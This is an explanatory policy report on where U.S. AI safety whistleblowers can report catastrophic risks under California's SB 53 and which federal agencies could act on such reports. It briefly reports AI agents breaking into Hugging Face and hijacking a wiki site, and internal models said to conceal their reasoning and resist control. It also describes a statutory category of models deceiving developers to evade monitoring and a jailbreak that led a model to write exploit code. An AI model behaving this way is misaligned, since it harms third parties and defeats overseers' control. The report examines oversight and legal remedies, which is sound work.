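# Federal jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risk and where AI safety whistleblowers can report in the United States

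## What AI safety whistleblowers report and why the recipient matters

An AI safety whistleblower is someone who works for an AI company and warns people inside or outside it that its systems or conduct could cause serious harm. In the United States, legal protection for these whistleblowers comes mainly from state law. The leading example is California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law in September 2025. SB 53 allows certain workers to report a catastrophic risk to "a federal authority" and prohibits their employer from retaliating by dismissing, demoting or otherwise punishing them. The statute does not define "a federal authority", and Congress has not created a federal agency to regulate AI.

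### Frontier developers and what their staff can see

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose training, including later fine-tuning, takes more than 10^26 computing operations. A "large" frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. The full text is in the AI policy database AGORA, under *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

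The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* lists only two publicly known frontier developers as of 26 January 2026, xAI and OpenAI, and classifies only OpenAI as a large one. The list is probably longer by now. Outsiders have to estimate which companies qualify, because the reports that SB 53 makes developers publish need not include the amount of computing used.

Staff at these companies see dangers early because the company trains a model, tests it and often uses it internally before anyone outside can run it. Some of the evidence also stays inside the company. Many current models write out their intermediate steps in a scratchpad, or "chain of thought". When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI researchers used those scratchpads to investigate, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI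 researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report.

Outsiders do sometimes discover problems, as when independent researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki site. But OpenAI had reportedly known about the hijacking for months, according to Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*. Turner, Scorah and Koch (2026) write in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the company stayed silent for weeks. On either account, employees were the first people who could have warned anyone.

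The gap is wider for unreleased models. In November 2026 the news site Axios, citing more than two dozen sources, reported that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI feared some internal models were too dangerous to release. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* (2026) summarises the claims that some models concealed how they reached their answers and that, in some tests, staff found it difficult or at times impossible to control the systems. Hardly anyone except other employees of the two companies could confirm or contradict these claims.

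### What counts as a catastrophic risk

California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk twice, in nearly the same words. The definition used for companies' duties refers to frontier models. The one used for whistleblowers, in the state's Labor Code, refers to "foundation models", meaning general-purpose models of any size. So a worker at a frontier developer can also report a danger from one of the company's smaller models.

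Both definitions start from a "foreseeable and material risk" that arises from the company's development, storage, use or deployment of a model. The statute attaches no probability to those words. The model must "materially contribute" to the harm, and the harm must be large: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. A fall in the value of shares does not count as property damage. All of the harm must come from a single incident, and in that incident the model must do at least one of these things:

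1. Give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. Carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight.
3. Evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that a model outputs if anyone could find substantially the same information from a source other than a foundation model. It also excludes lawful federal government activity, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

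Suppose an engineer learns that a model running unattended could attack a hospital chain's computers. She expects an attack to cause 15 deaths, 45 serious injuries and little property damage. The risk qualifies because one incident would kill or seriously injure 60 people, but small changes to these facts would disqualify it.

| The engineer expects | Catastrophic risk? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 15 deaths and 45 serious injuries in one unattended attack | Yes | Deaths and serious injuries count together, and 60 is more than 50 |
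| 10 deaths and 40 serious injuries | No | 50 is not more than 50 |
| 60 people harmed, but 15 in each of four unrelated attacks | Probably not | No single incident passes the threshold |
| 60 people harmed, with a person directing the model throughout | No | The model has human oversight and has not evaded control |
| 50 people harmed and $1.2 billion lost, $300 million of it in share value | No | Only $900 million counts |
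| 50 people harmed and $1.2 billion in damaged equipment and stolen funds | Yes | Passing either threshold is enough |

The fourth row is the strangest because, as LawAI points out, the definition covers a human who uses a model to build a biological weapon but not a cyberattack that a human directs, no matter how many people it kills.

No engineer can reliably predict whether there would be 50 casualties or 60. SB 53 eases this problem by requiring only "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger exists, so the engineer need not be right. LawAI still worries that such a high and hard-to-calculate threshold will keep people quiet. That seems a fair worry, because someone deciding whether to risk a career will tend to read the threshold literally.

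SB 53 also uses the term "critical safety incident", mostly for events that have already happened. The whistleblower chapter lists four kinds. The first is unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their theft or alteration, when it results in death, injury or property damage. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The third is loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. The fourth, which requires no harm, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, which gives workers something more definite to cite than a forecast.

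### The two conditions for protection

A worker who correctly reports a danger can still have no legal protection. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer, et al., 2025), which California's governor requested, found that existing whistleblower laws tend to apply when the worker reports on a subject the law covers and follows the established procedure, which usually means going to a recipient the law permits.

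Whistleblower laws often fail to cover AI warnings because most of these laws protect only reports of lawbreaking. California's general statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects an employee who reports what she reasonably believes to be a violation of the law. If no law forbids training or releasing a dangerous model, a report that a company is about to do so describes no violation. Bommasani and colleagues gave the example of a company that releases a model without following its own safety policy, which may be alarming but legal.

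SB 53 has since closed part of that gap. A large frontier developer must now publish a safety framework and comply with it, so violating the framework is illegal and any employee can report it. SB 53 also protects reports of catastrophic risk where nobody has broken the law, but only if they come from "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

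*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that there is no single federal whistleblower law. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only when a government employee makes them. Federal protections for private-sector workers generally cover particular kinds of wrongdoing. For example, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after the collapse of Enron and the Dodd-Frank Act after the 2008 financial crisis, both with finance in mind. Most state laws protect only reports of legal violations, though the paper names New York as the exception. An AI company employee who reports securities fraud therefore has a federal statute written for that purpose, but one who reports that a model could help someone make a pathogen generally does not.

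The second condition, the recipient, gets less attention but can matter just as much. Under SB 53, a covered employee may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee who has the power to investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include journalists or independent safety organisations.

That omission came up around the start of October 2026, when OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The company suspected them of leaking details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher. OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal, whose report Hindustan Times reprinted, that the researchers had violated policies for handling sensitive information and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns. All three say they never shared confidential information with anyone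 outside the company.

Whoever is right, the law would probably not have helped them. Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock, a senior policy director at LawAI, who wrote that existing law protects California whistleblowers who report to the government, law enforcement or someone inside the company. He knew of no law that protects disclosures to an outside safety group, and he thought there probably should not be one. An engineer could therefore lose her job for sending a nonprofit a memo that the law would have protected her for sending to the state attorney general.

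One reason to restrict who may receive a disclosure is that it can expose trade secrets. Bommasani and colleagues add that people can misuse the information to compromise safety and security. A government office can at least keep a document confidential by law. But the restriction makes sense only if the permitted recipients can act on what they receive, because protecting the worker legally does not by itself get the problem addressed.

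### Daniel Kokotajlo and the "Right to Warn" letter

Employees at AI companies were already arguing over both conditions in 2024, and the immediate obstacle was a contract. Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher to forecast AI progress. In 2023 he told Sam Altman, the chief executive, that the company should "pivot to safety". Altman seemed to agree, Kokotajlo later said, but little changed. He resigned in April 2024, writing to his team that he had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly" as its systems approached human-level intelligence.

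OpenAI's exit paperwork included a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. The journalist Kelsey Piper, who saw the document, reported in Vox that the ban on criticism lasted for life and that even acknowledging the agreement's existence would violate it, according to a passage quoted by the blogger Simon Willison. A departing employee who refused to sign could lose all vested equity, meaning shares already earned. Kokotajlo refused and was prepared to give up all of his equity, which was worth about $1.7 million and made up the vast majority of his net worth, according to a New York Times report reprinted by the NZ Herald.

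On 23 May 2024, the week after Piper's story, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not do so, whether or not they had signed the agreement. It also released most of them from the non-disparagement terms, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported. Altman said he was embarrassed not to have known about the agreements. The change came from press coverage, and no whistleblower statute played any part in it.

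On 4 June 2024, thirteen people published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). By TIME's count, eleven were current or former OpenAI employees and two came from Google DeepMind, and six withheld their names. They argued that AI companies hold substantial non-public information about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work, but have only weak obligations to share it with governments. They wrote that employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but that confidentiality agreements silenced them. Ordinary whistleblower law did not help, they said, because it focuses on illegal activity and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

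They asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. No agreements that forbid criticism over risk, and no use of equity to punish it.
2. An anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation.
3. A culture of open criticism, in which staff may also speak to the public if they protect trade secrets.
4. No retaliation against those who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

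The fourth was the most contentious. The signatories accepted that workers should first use an adequate anonymous process once one existed, but wanted workers to be free to go to the public until then. OpenAI replied that it already had ways for employees to raise concerns, including an anonymous hotline.

SB 53's whistleblower chapter has since taken effect, on 1 January 2026 according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* (2025). A federal bill to protect AI whistleblowers was still pending in early November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

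California did not adopt the letter's idea of an independent expert organisation as a recipient of reports. Under SB 53, a worker who wants to go outside the company about a danger that breaks no law can report only to the state attorney general or "a federal authority". LawAI doubts both options, because the state attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene without a legal violation and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks. Yet people would ordinarily expect the federal government to deal with the dangers on SB 53's list, such as biological weapons and large autonomous cyberattacks. Who in the federal government may receive a report about one of these dangers, and who can act on it?

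## What gives a federal agency authority over a risk

Both questions are about jurisdiction, the power that a statute gives an agency to deal with a subject. An engineer deciding where to send a warning about a model should consider four parts of that power separately, because she may need all of them and an agency can have any one without the others.

| Power | What it allows | An example of the power on its own |
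|---|---|---|
| Receive a report | Taking in reports under fixed rules, for instance on confidentiality and replies | NASA collects confidential safety reports from pilots and mechanics but does not regulate airlines |
| Protect the reporter | Deciding whether an employer retaliated, and ordering it to rehire or compensate the worker | The Labor Department can get a nuclear worker's job back but has no power over the reactor |
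| Investigate | Compelling evidence through inspections and subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) | The National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes but can only recommend changes |
| Order a remedy | Making a company fix a danger, stop an activity or pay a penalty | A federal court can order a company to stop but cannot go looking for dangers itself |

Any office can accept reports, so the power to receive them is the easiest to get, but it is also the least useful on its own. California's SB 53 forbids an employer to punish an engineer for writing to a federal agency, but a state law cannot require that agency to read the letter, let alone empower it to demand the company's test results.

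The kind of remedy an agency can impose also matters. If a model running unattended could attack a hospital chain, an agency that can only fine the company afterwards protects patients only to the extent that the prospect of a fine makes the company careful. To prevent the attack itself, the agency needs the power to order changes beforehand.

### Congress decides what an agency may do

A federal agency has only the powers that Congress gives it, however serious the danger. The Supreme Court said in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986) that an agency "literally has no power to act" until Congress confers power on it. The president can direct how an agency uses its existing powers, but an executive order generally cannot give it new ones over private companies.

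Technology changes faster than statutes do, so agencies try to apply old laws to new subjects. The Supreme Court has made that harder. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), it ruled 6–3 that the Environmental Protection Agency had exceeded its authority under the Clean Air Act. The agency had interpreted the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants to include moving electricity generation from coal to gas, wind and solar.

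The Court called its reasoning the major questions doctrine. Judges first ask whether the agency is claiming a power of great economic and political significance, and they grow more suspicious if the agency has never used the power before or if Congress has considered granting it and declined. If the power is that significant, the agency needs more than a plausible reading of the statute and must point to "clear congressional authorization".

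If an agency used an old statute on hazardous products to order a company to stop training a frontier model, a court would probably treat the order as a major question, and the agency would probably lose. The industry is enormous, the agency would have no history of such orders, and Congress has debated AI bills at length without giving any agency that authority. The agency would be much more likely to win if it stuck to its usual work, such as recalling a faulty medical device that happened to run on AI.

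*NFIB v. OSHA*, also from 2022, is a close parallel. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the Labor Department agency that regulates workplace safety, had told large employers to require Covid vaccination or testing. The Court blocked the rule because OSHA's statute covers the dangers of work, while Covid was a danger of daily life. A model that could attack hospitals mostly endangers people who do not work for its developer, so OSHA would face the same objection.

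*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended Chevron deference, the forty-year practice of courts accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, in small disputes as well as large ones. They can still find the agency's view persuasive, and Congress can still expressly leave a matter to the agency's discretion.

Later rulings have not loosened these limits. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (February 2026), the Court held that a 1977 emergency law allowing the president to "regulate" imports did not allow him to impose tariffs. Three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine and the other three relied on an ordinary reading of the statute, so a broad reading of an old law can fail under either approach.

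Congress itself has far more freedom, and could create a strong AI regulator if it described the job clearly. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court upheld a broad grant of power to the telecommunications regulator because Congress had given the agency adequate guidance on how to use that power. An AI regulator might still have to go to court to collect fines. Under *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) cannot impose civil penalties for fraud through its in-house judges, because the accused has a right to a jury.

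None of these cases stops an agency from reading a whistleblower's report, asking the company about it or passing it on. They become an obstacle when the agency tries to compel something. Old statutes may already cover parts of the problem. Bommasani and colleagues suggested that existing authorities could address some of the harms AI causes, and that reviewing them would help identify where new ones are needed.

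### Nuclear power has all four

In nuclear power, Congress has provided for all four powers. A company needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to operate a commercial reactor, and anyone who works there can take a safety concern directly to the NRC. The agency calls such a concern an allegation, which it defines as a claim of "impropriety or inadequacy" in an activity it regulates. The worker does not have to identify a broken rule. Many warnings about AI fall outside the law because they don't involve one.

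The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) received 261 allegations in 2024, down from 268 the year before, according to its *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report Calendar Year 2024*. Each allegation typically contains one to three concerns. Over five years, the agency substantiated about 22% of concerns about reactors and 47% of those about other users of radioactive material. So even in a mature industry with well-understood machines and trained staff, the agency does not substantiate most reactor concerns, and it needs enough people to identify the valid ones.

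The NRC's Office of Investigations, which employs federal criminal investigators, can investigate suspected deliberate violations of the rules. It closed 62 investigations in the year to September 2025, each within 12 months, according to its *Office of Investigations Annual Report Fiscal Year 2025*. In one case, investigators found that a senior reactor operator had deliberately filed inaccurate records, another operator had skipped steps in a procedure, and a technician had failed to properly check and decontaminate exposed workers. The NRC identified six apparent violations. Mediation with the company led to a confirmatory order, which makes the agreed corrections legally binding.

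The NRC's fines are small. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026) counts 71 escalated enforcement actions in 2025. Of these, 56 ended in a notice of violation with no fine. The NRC proposed fines in 12 others, totalling $203,400, or about $17,000 each, with none against a reactor operator. A much bigger threat is that the NRC can modify, suspend or revoke a licence. It can also ban individuals from the industry for life. AI developers hold no comparable federal licence.

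The Labor Department decides whether a worker gets their job back. Under section 211, reproduced in OSHA's *Energy Reorganization Act (ERA)*, a nuclear worker has 180 days to complain of retaliation. The section mostly protects reporting violations, refusing to commit them and taking part in official proceedings, but it also covers other action that serves the purposes of the nuclear safety laws.

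The worker must show that a protected act contributed to the punishment. The employer can still win by showing with "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same thing anyway. The department has 30 days to investigate and 90 days to issue an order. If the worker wins, the department must order reinstatement with back pay and can add damages. The employer also pays her legal costs if she asks. A worker who has waited a year without a final decision can start again in federal court.

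Section 211 also forbids the NRC to delay action on a substantial safety hazard because a retaliation complaint is pending. If the Labor Department finds no retaliation, the NRC may not treat that as evidence that the hazard does not exist, which makes sense because an employee fired for good reason may still have reported a real hazard.

The NRC can also investigate retaliation and punish the employer for it. It opened 23 such investigations in fiscal 2025 and closed 25. The Labor Department completed 43 section 211 cases in fiscal 2018 and 16 in fiscal 2023, according to OSHA. The drop could mean that retaliation became rarer or that workers gave up on the process. The department has also proposed leaving OSHA with only the retaliation claims under the general workplace safety law, according to JD Supra, which would presumably send nuclear cases to another office.

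### An allegation at the St. Lucie plant

In 2024, workers at St. Lucie, a two-reactor nuclear plant in Florida, told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that people in the operations department were afraid to raise safety concerns. The NRC calls this a "chilled work environment". It received 20 allegations from people at the site that year, up from four in 2023. The median for an operating plant in 2024 was three. The NRC reviews a two-reactor plant more closely when it receives more than three times the median number of allegations.

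An NRC assessor led a team that interviewed about 75 people in operations. The team concluded that most operators would not take a nuclear safety concern up their chain of command and that senior managers' behaviour had caused the problem. Concerns went through a union representative instead. The Tributary reported that staff believed top officials had "the singular focus of furthering production goals". In Straight Arrow's *Florida nuclear plant workers feared retaliation over safety concerns*, an NRC spokesman said the company had noticed the problem first and the NRC confirmed it in June 2024.

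The company made changes, and inspectors returned in December 2024 and March 2025 to check them. In March they interviewed 29 people and found no new problems with the safety culture. The NRC later concluded that the plant had operated safely throughout 2025 and kept it under normal oversight.

The NRC accepted the general complaint and got the company to act on it, but it did not substantiate any of the six concerns from workers who said they had personally suffered retaliation. Proving why a manager punished one worker is much harder than establishing that 75 people are nervous. The NRC closed all six concerns, and a third of the people who raised them decided not to pursue them.

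The NRC still has its formal powers but has fewer people to use them. In 2026 it approved changes that cut safety inspection resources for existing large reactors by about 38%, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators that the agency had lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired 59, as FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism* reported.

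Some of the changes affect inspections like the one the NRC did at St. Lucie in June 2024, which examined how the plant finds and fixes its own problems and whether staff felt free to speak up. The NRC has done these inspections at each plant every two years. NRC meeting notes describe a plan to move them to a list of infrequent inspections and compensate with more annual sampling. At the same meeting, industry representatives cited a recommendation that the NRC stop examining whether workers feel free to raise concerns. An AI agency could likewise have strong legal powers but no staff to use them.

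### What 30 whistleblower cases can support

An agency also needs people to come forward. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) studied past whistleblowers to work out how the government should design an office for AI whistleblowers. They drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one from Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, a whistleblower support group. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries.

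They spent roughly 90 to 180 minutes on each case, reading interviews, news reports and academic work to fill in 58 fields about the person, the organisation, the wrongdoing and the motives. They left a field blank when the evidence was unclear, so many results are ranges. For example, employers retaliated in 57–67% of cases. Half of the whistleblowers first went to someone outside the organisation, and at least 83% eventually did.

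Their recommendations draw on the 30 cases to very different degrees:

| Recommendation | Evidence from the 30 cases | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Pay rewards as a share of the penalty | Money was among the motives in 8 cases, though only 4 people used a process that could have paid them | Experiments, economic models and the SEC's programme, which pays 10–30% |
| Allow anonymous reports | Only 4 people sought anonymity, while at least 17 suffered retaliation | The argument that an employer cannot easily punish someone it cannot identify |
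| Staff the office well | At least 12 people doubted that anyone would act on their report | The SEC received about 25,000 tips in fiscal 2024, and critics put its team at 30–50 people |
| Advise potential whistleblowers | A general impression that many were highly distressed | A study in which 13 of 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers reported stress-related health problems |

Beri and Baker acknowledge several weaknesses. Their sample contains only famous people whose reports eventually succeeded, with no comparison group of people who stayed silent or whose reports failed, so it cannot show that rewards or anonymity would bring in more reports. The anonymity figure is especially doubtful because people who stay anonymous are less likely to appear on a list of famous whistleblowers. Even in a representative sample, 4 out of 30 would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 4% to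 31%. Motives are also difficult to judge from press coverage, and one author, Beri, built and analysed the dataset.

The case for rewards therefore rests mainly on the outside evidence. But a reward that is a share of a penalty can be paid only if someone broke a law and an agency can punish the violation. This matters a great deal for AI, because a reward of 30% of the penalty would give nothing to an engineer who reports a dangerous but legal model.

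The finding about doubt is more useful, although it is also imprecise. Between 40% and 83% of the whistleblowers feared that nobody would act. In *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a guide for groups that campaign on AI risk and whistleblowing, Ganz and Koch (2026) call this fear the primary deterrent to whistleblowing. They cite no study for this claim, but it fits the cases. They argue that an agency with the power to act is as important as legal protection. They also want any agency that receives AI reports to have technical experts, keep identities confidential, publish figures on outcomes and reply by fixed deadlines. The European Union's Whistleblower Directive, for example, requires an acknowledgement within seven days and substantive feedback within three months.

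### The EU's AI Office

The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models and already takes reports from AI company insiders. The Commission opened the office's whistleblower channel at the end of November 2025 (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). Employees, contractors, shareholders and board members can use it.

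The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* lets insiders report anonymously in any official EU language and attach documents. Through a secure inbox, the AI Office can ask follow-up questions without learning who they are. That should help with AI reports, since the first message will rarely contain everything an investigator needs. Outsiders have a separate complaints channel, which is not anonymous.

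The AI Office can act on what it learns. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has allowed the Commission to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, restrict their sale in the EU and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The AI Office opened its reporting channel about eight months before the Whistleblower Directive was due to cover reports about the AI Act, on 2 August 2026. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* quotes the Commission's warning that people who broke a non-disclosure agreement to report had no legal protection from retaliation yet. The directive works through each member state's national law, so the AI Office does not itself reinstate anyone who is fired for reporting. The NRC and the Labor Department similarly divide the work of receiving reports and handling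 retaliation.

A report to the EU's AI Office has to concern a violation of the AI Act. The Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to public safety, so a developer that knows about such a danger and ignores it may be breaking the law for that reason alone. This covers dangers that might break no law in the United States.

An engineer in San Francisco could apparently use the channel if her employer offers its models in Europe, since it is open to people with a professional connection to the developer. But a directive that works through European national law may do little for her if her employer fires her in California. SB 53's list of protected recipients includes no foreign regulator, so it would not clearly help her either, and she could lose her protection by reporting to an agency with real power over AI models.

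## Federal security and technology agencies

Six federal agencies that an AI whistleblower might approach already deal with frontier AI or with the harms it could cause: the Commerce Department's AI testing centre and its export-control bureau, the federal cybersecurity agency, the National Security Agency, the Energy Department and the FBI. None of them currently has a general right to be told about the dangers developers find, a right the federal government briefly had under President Biden.

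### The 2023 reporting duty

In October 2023, Biden signed an executive order on AI that relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law about supplying the national defence. The Act lets the government demand information from companies about the country's industrial capacity. Under the order, a company using more than 10^26 operations to train a model had to tell the government about the training, how it protected the model's weights, and the results of its safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological data such as DNA sequences, the threshold was 10^23 operations.

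In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. BIS never finalized the rule. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* now lists it as defunct.

The order gave employees no reporting channel of their own, but it could have helped them indirectly. A company that deliberately withheld a required test result would have broken the law, so an employee could have reported a legal violation rather than only a concern. One president created the requirement and the next ended it, both without a vote in Congress.

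### What the six agencies can do now

No general federal duty has replaced it, so the agencies depend on the powers they hold for other purposes.

| Agency | Receive a report | Protect the reporter | Investigate | Order a remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce's AI testing centre (CAISI) | Informally | No | Only if the company cooperates | No |
| Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) | Yes, about exports | No | Yes, about exports | Yes, through export licences and penalties |
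| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Yes, about cyber incidents and software flaws | No | In a few narrow cases | Only for civilian federal agencies |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Informally | No, except its own staff and contractors | No | Only for military and classified systems |
| Energy Department | Yes, especially from its contractors' staff | Only its contractors' staff | Yes, about nuclear secrets | Through a court, about nuclear secrets |
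| FBI | Yes, about crimes | Indirectly, because some retaliation is a crime | Yes, about crimes | No, that is for prosecutors and courts |

### CAISI

An engineer's letter would probably reach its best-informed readers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which does research and writes voluntary standards. It started under Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it CAISI in 2025. It was recently renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), to match the president's preferred term for AI. Most documents from 2026 use the name CAISI.

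CAISI tests models that companies agree to share. If an engineer wrote to CAISI that a model was deceiving its developer, staff could look for the behaviour in any version they had, ask the company about it, or pass the letter to an agency with legal powers. They could not demand the company's internal logs, and they could not test the model if the company had never shared it.

The centre also has a small budget and unstable leadership. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, left after three months, and NIST's director has run the centre since. The centre has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked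 to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear this will let politics affect the findings, while others think it could bring the centre more attention and money.

### The executive order of 2 June 2026

In June 2026 Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order that gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to design a voluntary framework for the government to test frontier models before release. The agencies must consult NIST and several White House offices. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is developing counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can choose those partners together with officials.

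The NSA's director decides which models the framework covers, based on a classified test of their hacking ability. The amount of computing used in training, which defines a frontier model in SB 53, does not determine coverage. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would apparently not be covered.

The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing them. Tech Policy Press reported that some officials had earlier compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that must approve new drugs before anyone can sell them. The White House sent a draft of the framework to the leading companies in July but had not published it by the end of that month, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

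The order creates no reporting channel for employees. Its only mention of insiders is in a list of safeguards against leaks and misuse when companies share models with the government. Still, the government's early access to models could make a tip more useful. If a company had volunteered its model, an engineer there who told government testers what to look for could save them much of a 30-day window.

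### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after Trump signed the order, his administration used an export law to force a frontier model off the market. Anthropic had released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

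Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a "jailbreak", a way of getting around Fable 5's safeguards. They prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities, and it wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, about the findings. According to Lau, Frame and Lennett's *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), senior officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused.

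On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, including foreigners in the United States and its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, who described it as making a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the vulnerabilities minor and already known. The company later reported that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic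 had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but the letter gave no details of the government's concern to weigh against it.

#### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. It takes effect immediately, without public consultation. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, but had never sent one this broad.

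Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two provisions on which the letter rested. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A BIS regulation allows the bureau to require a licence when an export might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The regulation was an odd basis for a ban that covered all foreigners, including Canadians.

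A more basic problem is that using a model may not count as exporting it. A user of Fable 5 receives its answers, but the weights stay on the company's servers. BIS advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked the power to control it.

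Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers Commerce's possible response that access might in effect give away the technology, because foreign companies can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training their own model on the answers. But BIS's rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exclude compiled software, even though a determined engineer can work backwards from it to the original code. The essay concludes that the directive's legal backing was "novel and uncertain".

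Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, was more sympathetic to the government. He thought a model's weights clearly qualified as technology, and that some of its answers might too, if they contained the information needed to build a controlled product such as attack software. But to justify banning all foreign access, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were not good enough. A judge might also have asked whether control over commercial AI models was a major question that Congress had to settle.

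Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company with developers in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. It dropped the case once the controls ended, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), from its lawyers' firm, Spencer Fane. The government can therefore try such controls again without a ruling either way on its authority.

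#### The objections and the settlement

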